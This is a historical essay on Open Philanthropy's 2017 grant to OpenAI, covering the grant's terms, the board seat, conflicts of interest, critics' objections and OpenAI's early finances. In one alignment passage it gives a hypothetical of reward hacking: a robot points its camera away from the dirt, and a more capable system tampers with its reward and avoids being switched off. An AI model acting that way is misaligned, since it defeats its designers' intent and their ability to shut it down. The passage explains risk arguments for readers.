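# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and the position of OpenAI's safety team

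## OpenAI and Open Philanthropy before the grant

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in California. Open Philanthropy is a funder, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Part of its money goes to reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had only a handful of people working on technical safety at the time. Whether the funding link influenced the problems they chose, and by what route, depends partly on what the two organisations were like before any money moved. (The funder has since changed its name, as Coefficient Giving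 (2025) announced in November of that year, but it was Open Philanthropy throughout the period of the grant.)

### A laboratory without shareholders

OpenAI announced its plans on 11 December 2015. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely ...", free of any need to earn a financial return, and promised to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders". Two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, signed the post. Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same role at OpenAI, and Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, became research director. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

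Altman, Brockman and Musk were also donors, along with Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The $1 billion was a pledge, not money OpenAI already held, and OpenAI's accounts show a much smaller organisation than that figure suggests.

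The founders wanted researchers to publish their work and intended to share any patents with the world. In *OpenAI Announced* (2015), Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, reproduced the founders' announcement on the day it came out. That text said AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own website in 2026, the sentence ended at "as possible". The edit is small, but it removed a safety condition from the founders' first statement on openness, which later became a matter of dispute.

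OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016, and the Internal Revenue Service granted it two months later, effective from the date of incorporation. *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes the application. In the application, OpenAI repeated the goal from its launch post and said it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations. It said it would release its research and software freely but intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. Its research plans included an agent that could learn many different games, a robot for housework and a system that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. Its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman.

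The founding documents, which OpenAI filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), state its purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit, with open-source release "when applicable". That clause does not mention safety, though OpenAI wrote on the registration form that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". The directors were therefore obliged to pursue a public benefit, but they could judge for themselves how much safety research this required.

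The legal form also determined who could make that judgement. OpenAI had no stock, so nobody could buy enough shares to replace the directors, as they could in an ordinary company. Under the bylaws of January 2016, the only voting members were the sitting directors, and only they could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws. The board, which could have between one and seven members with one vote each, therefore chose its own successors. The certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to charitable purposes. No director or other private person could take a share of its income, and if OpenAI closed, its remaining assets would go to another charity or to government. Directors of a Delaware nonprofit owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and the public it exists to benefit, as OpenAI affirmed in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI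 and California AG* (2025).

Donors did not get a vote, however much they gave, and unless the board resolved otherwise, OpenAI kept "complete control and discretion" over how to use contributions. A funder who wanted a say could negotiate conditions beforehand, withhold later payments, or persuade the staff. It could also ask the existing directors to elect someone of its choosing, who would then have at least one-seventh of the votes. This could create a conflict of interest, but under the bylaws, a contract with an organisation whose officer also sat on OpenAI's board was not void for that reason alone if the disinterested directors approved it knowing the facts, or if the terms were fair to OpenAI.

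The bylaws omit a safeguard that the founders had discussed some six weeks earlier. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) released during a legal fight with Musk, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The board had general authority over everything OpenAI did, so it could still have stopped a release, but nothing obliged the staff to seek its approval for a dangerous one.

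Musk doubted the structure from the start, replying to Altman that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. (He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and later sued over OpenAI's move away from its original form. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026.) The other founders thought a nonprofit suited a laboratory with no products or revenue. According to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, they also believed that progress would come more from top researchers' ideas than from supercomputers. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that large clusters of machines helped but good people mattered more. While the founders believed this, donations looked sufficient. By the summer of 2017, Sutskever was writing that hardware spending needed to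 rise exponentially each year, and the founders were discussing a for-profit company.

### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors of all sizes based on strong evidence of cost-effectiveness. Tuna and Moskovitz set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. According to Open Philanthropy, they intended to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Also in 2011, GiveWell and Good Ventures began a joint project called GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause and any kind of gift. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

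Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell when it recommended the OpenAI grant. The two separated legally on 1 June 2017, according to *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017). Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants. According to GiveWell, Good Ventures paid for most of the grants they identified and most of the project's running costs. Tuna also sat on GiveWell's board. With so few donors to satisfy, Open Philanthropy could back projects that a charity evaluator serving the general public would have found hard to defend.

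Its method was to choose causes first and grantees second. Open Philanthropy looked for causes that did well on some combination of three criteria:

- Importance: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, including any change in the odds of a global catastrophe.
- Neglectedness: how little attention the problem gets from others, major philanthropists in particular.
- Tractability: whether a funder has clear ways of contributing to significant progress.

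Staff briefly surveyed many causes, studied the promising ones in more depth, and then hired specialists to make grants in the areas they had selected. They chose the first areas in 2015 and 2016. Karnofsky described the approach to individual grants as "hits-based", meaning that most could fail as long as a few were very successful. He also wanted major decisions to rest heavily on the views of individual leaders and programme officers, so his own change of mind about AI is part of the institution's history.

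In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) recalled first encountering the idea of catastrophic risk from AI in 2007 and wondering why almost nobody with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons that they had not explained. After getting to know machine learning researchers, he concluded that no field had taken responsibility for the question, so the experts' silence was weak evidence of safety. The people who had raised the issue early came largely from effective altruism, a community that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Karnofsky had once considered AI risk one of the community's strange preoccupations. By 2016 he considered himself an advocate of work on it, and called the community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group".

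### The case for AI risk in 2016

Open Philanthropy announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. Its argument began with what it called transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is deliberately broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI hoped to build and which means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A system that greatly sped up one important science could be transformative without being general. Karnofsky was moderately confident that the probability of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more.

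In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky described two main dangers. People might misuse a very powerful technology, or the technology might cause a catastrophic accident by pursuing a badly specified goal too effectively. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* describes the most extreme version of such an accident, in which a machine far more intelligent than people gains a decisive advantage over them and acts in ways incompatible with human well-being. The machine would need neither consciousness nor ill will. Karnofsky did not think such an accident likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions. The case for the issue's importance rested on expected value, in which a small probability multiplied by enormous stakes can outweigh a large probability of something ordinary. Readers who distrust this reasoning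 will find the rest of the argument much less compelling.

AI safety received little funding before the grant. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a February 2017 guest post by Seb Farquhar for AI Impacts, roughly estimates that spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes, and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, spread over more than 50 organisations. Provisional data from AI Impacts put equity deals with AI startups at about $5 billion in 2016, more than 700 times as much as safety spending that year. The OpenAI grant, at $10 million a year, would exceed the 2016 estimate for the whole safety field.

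OpenAI did not fit the criterion well. Karnofsky knew of the $1 billion commitment, and he named Musk, through OpenAI, as the one other private funder working on AI risk at a similar scale. He conceded that well-funded laboratories might cover all the important work. A general shortage of money for safety was a good reason to enter the field, but it did not explain why OpenAI would need a philanthropist's help. The scarce resource in 2016 was senior staff time, and Karnofsky warned that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large sums in the area. It recommended the $30 million grant about ten months later.

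### Reliability and alignment

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been about tractability. If transformative AI were decades off and worked quite differently from current systems, research done in 2016 might be useless. He changed his view partly because he came to think transformative AI could arrive within 20 years, and partly because he learned from conversations with researchers about technical problems that seemed worth working on whenever it arrived. These problems fall into two groups.

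Machine learning reliability is the work of making learned systems behave predictably, especially on data unlike the data they learned from. For example, a car that has learned to recognise stop signs from photographs taken in fine weather may drive past a sign half covered in snow. A more reliable system would recognise the sign, or at least detect that the image was unfamiliar and slow down. These problems cost companies money today, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them.

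Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Suppose a household robot earns points for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt. It could earn them by cleaning the floor or by pointing the camera at the ceiling. Either would satisfy its reward function, the rule that scores it, so the fault would lie in the rule. A robot's owner would soon notice the problem, but Karnofsky worried about a far more capable system that could tamper with its own reward signal and then avoid being switched off so that it kept earning points. Tests might not reveal such behaviour at all, because a system would need considerable skill and access to the real world before it could use this strategy.

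The two strands overlap. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, described misalignment risk broadly enough to cover both when he asked, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), whether AI systems "will reliably do what we want them to do". Karnofsky's list of promising problems in May 2016 likewise ranged from detecting unfamiliar inputs to learning people's values from their behaviour. The difference still matters for judging a funder's influence, because a laboratory might well pay for reliability research out of self-interest. In 2016, few people outside the circle worried about existential risk had much reason to pay for work on systems that did not yet exist.

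That circle was small, and two of its members both advised Open Philanthropy and worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher and the first leader of OpenAI's safety team, was one of three technical advisors whom Karnofsky described as close friends and consulted most on when transformative AI might arrive. Paul Christiano, another advisor who went to work at OpenAI, had set out an approach to alignment in a series of blog posts, and Karnofsky's list included problems arising from it. In June 2016 Karnofsky added a pointer to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Amodei and Christiano wrote with others. He admitted some concern about an "echo chamber", and by May his staff had requested conversations with 35 researchers outside their usual contacts, including skeptics, and held 25. But people who would later do safety research at OpenAI had already done a good deal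 to shape Open Philanthropy's idea of which safety research was useful. Any resemblance between OpenAI's later papers and Open Philanthropy's list is therefore not enough to show that the grant influenced the research, since the same few people contributed to both.

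## The March 2017 grant: terms, reasons and personal ties

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed instead to fund the whole laboratory and take part in governing it. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasoning on a public grant page, largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure. The investigator responsible for the grant reviewed the page but did not write it, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. Both organisations were therefore willing to see this account published, and it may understate any friction between them.

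### General support instead of a safety grant

The terms gave OpenAI $10 million a year and gave Karnofsky and one other director joint oversight of its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation's record of the award, lists the purpose as "for general support", so OpenAI could spend the money on any of its work.

If Open Philanthropy had restricted the grant to safety research, OpenAI would have had to spend the money on safety researchers and related expenses such as their computers, and Open Philanthropy could have checked that it did. Such a restriction has less effect when a laboratory already plans to pay for some safety research, because it can use the grant for that research and spend its own money elsewhere. But OpenAI had so few safety researchers that $10 million a year would probably have forced it to hire more.

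The general support grant set no such minimum. OpenAI could have spent all $30 million on game-playing agents without breaking any term Open Philanthropy published. Open Philanthropy also knew that OpenAI worked mostly on advancing the state of the art. The grant could affect safety research only through Karnofsky's seat on the board, persuasion, or OpenAI's hope of another grant.

The prospect of renewal gave OpenAI a loose incentive. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking", so the partnership could pass even if only Open Philanthropy's thinking had changed. Before renewing, it would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement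 was helping it become one. It published no target for the number of safety researchers or papers.

Karnofsky did describe such measures for the field as a whole in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), the transcript of a public question-and-answer session. Staff could count the people working on safety, count again two years later, and ask Open Philanthropy's technical advisors how good the people and their research were. At OpenAI, the headcount would have given a clear before-and-after comparison. The advisors' assessment would have been less useful, since two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked there.

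### The case for joining a laboratory

Karnofsky told the June audience that philanthropists knew how to help build an academic field. But many of the best people in AI, and much of the prestige, were in industry, where Open Philanthropy had "no idea how to make a difference". On the grant page, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to become closely involved with an organisation outside academia and government that met three tests:

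- It was explicitly working towards transformative AI.
- It was advancing the state of the art in AI research.
- It employed top AI researchers.

Open Philanthropy thought such organisations would probably be essential to reducing AI risk. They could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable among other AI researchers, and help shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close. Better career options would draw more people into safety research, including at other institutions.

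Open Philanthropy thought only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, clearly passed. Vicarious, an AI startup, might have passed too, but it published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be sure. This judgement relied heavily on the technical advisors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, which created a potential conflict of interest.

One reader disputed the shortlist in the comments under Ben Hoffman's April 2017 blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. The reader pointed out that Facebook's AI laboratory described its goal as systems with "human level intelligence", and thought Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu belonged on any list that included OpenAI. But a longer list would probably have led to the same grant. Karnofsky said in June that "we can't make a grant to Google Brain", whereas Open Philanthropy could make one to OpenAI. Every other laboratory in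 the discussion was a company or part of one, so OpenAI was the only one that a foundation could join by making an ordinary grant.

The size of the grant depended on how soon transformative AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy thought AI risk would matter disproportionately if it arrived within 20 years. In that case, it considered it fairly likely that OpenAI would be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. If transformative AI is 50 years away, a funder has decades to build up a field and correct its mistakes, but if it is ten years away, the laboratories already at the frontier will make many of the decisions, and a funder with no connection to them will have little say. As with AI risk in general, a large enough payoff could justify the grant even if short timelines were the less likely case. The forecast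 about OpenAI's importance has held up well.

The evidence that Open Philanthropy could influence OpenAI was weaker than the evidence that OpenAI was an important laboratory. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with its own staff. Both organisations were in San Francisco, and some of their people already knew each other. Open Philanthropy also thought the two started from different assumptions about AI risk, which gave them something to discuss. Karnofsky later called this combination a "sweet spot", because Open Philanthropy had deeper roots in the safety community than OpenAI did, and OpenAI's leaders seemed willing to listen. These were reasons to expect good conversations, but Open Philanthropy gave no example of a decision that OpenAI had made differently because of its advice.

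Open Philanthropy wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety, and also to learn about the field, meet top researchers and promote its own ideas more effectively. In June Karnofsky said the aim was less to speed up OpenAI in its existing form than for "the shape of this organization to be partly determined by our input". He called the grant "a big risky swing" and said he had concerns about it.

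Open Philanthropy said it expected more from a close relationship with OpenAI than from supporting "any particular line of research". It found predictions more than ten years ahead very hard to make, and thought the relationship would let it respond to many possible situations. Open Philanthropy did not commission particular papers, so if the grant changed OpenAI's safety work, the change is more likely to have been in how much of it OpenAI did, and how seriously its leaders took it, than in a topic chosen by the funder.

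Before deciding, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders and consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. According to Karnofsky, these included two of the groups most worried about advanced AI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He said his staff had "really laid out the pros and cons with them", but he did not say what the two groups had advised.

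### The disagreement over sharing AI

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original ideas about how to make AI safe. At its launch, OpenAI had emphasised spreading AI widely, and its announcement at first included the word "safely" as a condition. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quoted the sentence with that word. Five days later, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted the same sentence without it. Unless the blog shortened the quotation, OpenAI had dropped the condition within a week.

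The Slate Star Codex essay, by the blogger Scott Alexander, was one of three sources that Open Philanthropy listed on its grant page. Alexander was responding to an interview in which Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman argued that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people contain the dangerous ones. Alexander thought this argument did not address the more serious danger of an AI that nobody could control.

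Alexander imagined two developers. One understands the danger and is willing to spend years testing a powerful system before switching it on. The other just wants to finish first. If the careful developer publishes the design, the careless one can copy it, skip the tests and run it at once, so the least careful person with enough computing power determines how soon such a system is used. The argument is strongest if AI can go from well below human ability to far above it very quickly, and if such a system is hard to control. He accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, sharing does some good, because it stops one company or government from using the only powerful AI to dominate everyone else.

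Open Philanthropy took the milder view that sharing AI widely might reduce the risks, or might increase them if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents.

OpenAI's leaders had already moved some way towards this view in private. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces emails from 2 January 2016 that became public through Musk's lawsuit. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever, writing to Musk, summarised the essay's argument without disputing it and concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing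 everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) also published the exchange, to show that Musk had known its mission did not require it to give AGI away.

By the time of the grant, OpenAI had publicly stated a version of this view. On its mission page, which Open Philanthropy archived and listed as a source, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but it expected in the long term to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Open Philanthropy wrote that it was no longer aware of any clear disagreements but would not be surprised by new ones.

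The two organisations now agreed in principle that some results might have to stay secret, but OpenAI had not yet said what kind of result would qualify, who would decide, or when the process would begin. The grant cannot explain OpenAI's change of view, because Sutskever sent his email more than a year before it.

Some outsiders doubted that OpenAI had changed its mind. One of Hoffman's readers had recently heard Musk tell a conference panel that AI needed to be democratised. Another replied that Sutskever and Brockman had each said they would not release anything dangerous. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity" and suggested distrusting all of OpenAI's specific promises, because they contradicted each other. Christiano, speaking only for himself, agreed that an unconditional commitment to publish everything could become a problem and wished OpenAI had "communicated about this differently".

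### The house on Delano Avenue

Open Philanthropy disclosed its closest personal ties to OpenAI in two sentences at the end of the grant page. Amodei and Christiano, the two advisors who worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

A Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima (2026) republished, describes the house, on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, in more detail. Brockman knew Daniela Amodei from Stripe and began spending time there. In 2015 he tried unsuccessfully to recruit Dario Amodei and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team. He became interested in some effective altruist ideas through Karnofsky. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016.

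Early that year, Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky had an argument at the house about how AI should be built. Brockman thought that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky were reluctant to share the boldest predictions with the public, and Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that they did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI. He later saw the argument as an early sign of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, the rival company that the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded after leaving in late 2020.

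Hagey and Jin based their account on interviews with people at both companies and people close to their leaders, a decade after the event and during a bitter rivalry. Later events may have influenced Brockman's memory of what the other two believed. Even so, if the account is broadly right, one of OpenAI's founders was hearing Karnofsky's views on AI about a year before the grant. The disclosure does not mention Brockman's visits, although elsewhere on the page Open Philanthropy acknowledged "informal relationships" between the two staffs. The money and the board seat therefore strengthened an existing connection, which makes their separate effect hard to measure.

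The connection grew closer after the grant. Brockman recruited Daniela Amodei to OpenAI, where she worked on engineering management and recruiting and later helped lead its work on language models. By the time she joined, she had married Karnofsky, one of the board members overseeing OpenAI's safety work. Karnofsky later went to Anthropic too, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was working there on safety planning for highly advanced AI. None of this had happened in March 2017, so it is poor evidence of anyone's motives at the time.

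The conflict of interest in March 2017 was serious. Karnofsky said that June that a programme officer usually proposed a grant, and he and Cari Tuna then questioned the proposal and gave final approval. If this grant followed that procedure, Karnofsky was one of two people approving money for an organisation that employed two of his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law, and whose board he would join. Open Philanthropy did not say that he had recused himself from the decision. It disclosed the ties, so readers could discount its judgement of OpenAI, but they had no second judgement from someone without those ties.

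The writer Sarah Constantin made this complaint in a comment under Hoffman's post, writing, "From the outside, this looks like nepotism". She did not mind personal relationships influencing which candidates a funder considers, but she thought impersonal criteria should decide among them, as when an employer interviews a friend without simply giving them the job. She found no comparison of candidates in Open Philanthropy's reasoning, which did not survey the organisations and individuals working on AI safety. She also worried that outsiders would find it hard to evaluate influence exercised in private.

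A blogger writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with Dario Amodei, answered that Open Philanthropy's grants were meant to achieve as much change as possible, not to be prizes in a fair competition, and that the other major laboratories could not accept donations. That is a reasonable defence of choosing OpenAI over Google, but it does not address Constantin's point about comparing OpenAI with other ways to spend $30 million on safety. Hoffman was less troubled by the friendships, since Open Philanthropy's much smaller grant to MIRI had involved similar conflicts of interest. He objected more to giving large sums to whoever already had the most money as a way to influence them.

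### What Hoffman thought the grant bought

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if $30 million meant as little to OpenAI as some defenders of the grant implied, OpenAI must have wanted something else in exchange for the board seat, most obviously endorsement. Those defenders had called the seat cheap because the grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. In Hoffman's view, Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a safety organisation by becoming a material supporter, and he called the transaction "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

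Hoffman's sum is correct. He had named the four grantees he was comparing in his earlier post. Open Philanthropy's grant records list awards of about $0.5 million to MIRI, $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute and $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a little over $9 million in all. The OpenAI grant was more than three times that total, and a single year's instalment exceeded it.

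Open Philanthropy had expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. Besides the argument from short timelines, it said that it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact. It also disliked providing too high a proportion of any organisation's funding. OpenAI had other substantial donors, so it could take a large grant without depending on Open Philanthropy, which was less true of the other groups Open Philanthropy had funded in the area. Aceso Under Glass noted that the MIRI grant was a much larger percentage of MIRI's budget. The gap in dollars therefore exaggerates any difference in how highly Open Philanthropy regarded the groups. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that communicating its full thinking on the size would be "prohibitively difficult", so outsiders could check only part of the case. Its general policy was that explaining its hopes and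 reservations about grants was valuable but complete transparency had drawbacks.

Hoffman's inference about endorsement has a weak premise. One commenter replied that the $1 billion was only a pledge, and that $30 million could be a much larger share of the money OpenAI had. OpenAI's later figures support this. It said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat more than $90 million from other donors. If OpenAI needed the cash, it may have given up the board seat for the money rather than for prestige.

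Hoffman replied that if the money was significant, Open Philanthropy was expanding an organisation whose work he believed made AI more dangerous, and it would have done better to fund safety research directly. He therefore thought the grant was a mistake whether the sum was large or small for OpenAI. Aceso Under Glass pointed out that Hoffman's second objection had nothing to do with the price of the board seat. If OpenAI was making the world less safe, supporting it was wrong at any price, and if it was not, the argument about validation proved little.

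Other readers asked whether OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, given its famous founders and its success in hiring. Hoffman replied that a donor who looked at AI safety in a year's time would find OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, hear little public criticism from the other groups it funded, and conclude that the experts agreed. This seems plausible. Open Philanthropy hoped that partnering with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable, whereas Hoffman feared that the safety community would lend its respectability to a laboratory that mostly worked on making AI more powerful. Both could happen at once, and neither side offered evidence about which effect would be larger.

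Constantin worried about OpenAI's choice of problems. Christiano was working on what he called "prosaic AI", meaning systems built with roughly the machine learning techniques researchers already had. Constantin thought this was a legitimate but comparatively easy problem, and that stronger systems would need entirely new mathematics or computer science. She feared that, with so much money and attention behind OpenAI, technical people would mistake the easier problem for the whole of AI safety. They would be glad to believe it, since it let them work on safety without leaving an ordinary career in machine learning.

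Christiano disagreed about where the difficulty lay. He understood MIRI's researchers to think his approach was probably impossible, not too easy. He put its chances at about 50%, and thought researchers should try the simpler approaches extensively before urging people to work on a much harder one. On this account, the grant could influence which problems the field chose just by making one existing research programme more visible than its rivals, even if Open Philanthropy asked for nothing. The programme was still small, though. In the same discussion, a few days after the grant became public, Christiano agreed with Hoffman that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment".

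## How much the money mattered to OpenAI

The 3% that the grant's defenders quoted to Ben Hoffman was a share of pledged money. It is better to compare the grant with what OpenAI received and spent. OpenAI had to report both to the Internal Revenue Service each year on Form 990, because it was a tax-exempt organisation. The figures below come from two databases of these returns, ProPublica's *Openai Inc* and Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

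| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.8 million | $33.2 million | $50.0 million |
| Total spending | $11.2 million | $28.7 million | $51.5 million |
| Pay and benefits | $7.1 million | $15.8 million | $15.4 million |
| Cloud computing | $2.3 million | part of $12.9 million in non-pay costs | $30.6 million |
| Net assets at year end | $2.6 million | $7.1 million | $2.2 million |

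If OpenAI received $10 million of the grant in both 2017 and 2018, Open Philanthropy covered about 35% of its spending in the first year and 19% in the second. The sum would have looked even larger when the two organisations agreed on it. OpenAI reported $13.8 million in contributions for 2016, but Siviq lists $3.8 million of that as the balance of a loan, which the lender had apparently turned into a gift. The other donations that year came to $10 million, the same as one instalment of the grant.

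OpenAI also had little in reserve. At the end of 2017 it held about $6.8 million in cash and savings, less than three months' spending at that year's average rate. A $10 million instalment covered about four months' spending at the 2017 rate and a little over two months' at the 2018 rate.

The difference between those rates came from computing. Pay and benefits hardly changed between 2017 and 2018, while the bill for cloud computing (renting processors in other companies' data centres) rose to 13 times its 2016 level and made up 59% of OpenAI's spending in 2018. Because the grant was general support, nobody can say which bills it paid. But if OpenAI spent it in the same proportions as its other money, almost $6 million of a $10 million instalment went on computing that year. In its return, OpenAI listed no technical safety research among its accomplishments for 2018. The technical accomplishments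 it described were a robot hand that could handle objects with unusual dexterity and a system that beat strong players of the team video game Dota 2.

### How OpenAI booked a $20 million pledge

OpenAI's 2018 tax return may refer to the grant. In *Schedule O*, an attachment to the return, OpenAI explained that a donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI counted the money as 2017 revenue in its audited accounts, which went by the date of the pledge, but as 2018 revenue on its tax return, which went by the date of payment. Without that money, OpenAI's revenue on the 2018 return would have been $30 million.

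OpenAI did not name the donor. It may have been Open Philanthropy, since $20 million is exactly what would have remained of its grant after a first payment of $10 million, and the year of the pledge fits too. But Open Philanthropy had described payments of $10 million a year, so $20 million in 2018 would have been two years' money at once. Another donor could easily have pledged the same round sum. If the pledge was Open Philanthropy's, it supplied 40% of OpenAI's 2018 revenue, twice the share a single instalment would have.

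The donor's identity also bears on how much influence Open Philanthropy had. OpenAI described the promised donation as unconditional, and ordinary accounting rules let an organisation count a promised donation immediately only if it is. A funder that has promised money unconditionally cannot threaten to withhold the next payment because it dislikes the grantee's safety work. So if this donation was the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy gave up that form of pressure when it made the grant, and its remaining financial leverage was the prospect of a renewal.

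### Musk and the other donors

The founders never came close to raising $1 billion in donations. Brockman and Altman had at first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI later said it had raised roughly $135 million in total, less than $45 million of it from Musk. Its tax returns support that total, showing $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. The grant was about 22% of the $135 million, or seven times the share that its defenders had suggested.

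Musk gave his own figure in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a report from the courtroom, reports that he conceded mentioning a billion-dollar commitment and put his contribution "in monetary terms" at $38 million. He said he had given less because he lost faith in the mission. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) covers the exchange in which OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned whether he had backed off his promise. By Musk's figure, Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths as large as all his donations. It was also up to a third of what OpenAI raised from everyone else.

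The timing of Musk's donations made the grant more valuable. According to *After I received these reassurances* (2026), another report from the trial, he testified that he had given $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year in rent for the main office, though he was vague about how long this lasted. At that rate, his cash gifts were twice Open Philanthropy's annual payment. In late 2017, while the founders were arguing over a for-profit company, he withheld his funding. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman, another of its original donors, stepped in to cover salaries and operations. With less than three months' cash, OpenAI had good reason to value a funder that had promised two more years of support.

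### What a small safety team cost

By a rough estimate, the grant far exceeded the cost of OpenAI's safety research. OpenAI reported 113 employees for 2018 and spent $15.4 million on their pay and benefits, or about $136,000 each. The average for 2016 was almost the same. At that rate, a safety team of two to four people would have cost about $270,000 to $550,000 a year.

That is probably too low. A Form 990's employee count includes people who worked for only part of the year, which lowers the average pay, and researchers earned more than most other staff. Dario Amodei received about $400,000 in 2018, including benefits, so four people at his level would have cost about $1.6 million. Sutskever, the highest-paid researcher in 2017, received about $763,000, and even four people on his pay would have cost only about $3.1 million.

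Safety researchers also need computing. Dividing the 2018 cloud bill equally among all employees gives about $270,000 each, or $1.1 million for a team of four. Adding pay at Sutskever's level brings the total to a little over $4 million, still less than half of one instalment. A team of two at average pay, without computing, would have used less than 3% of an instalment.

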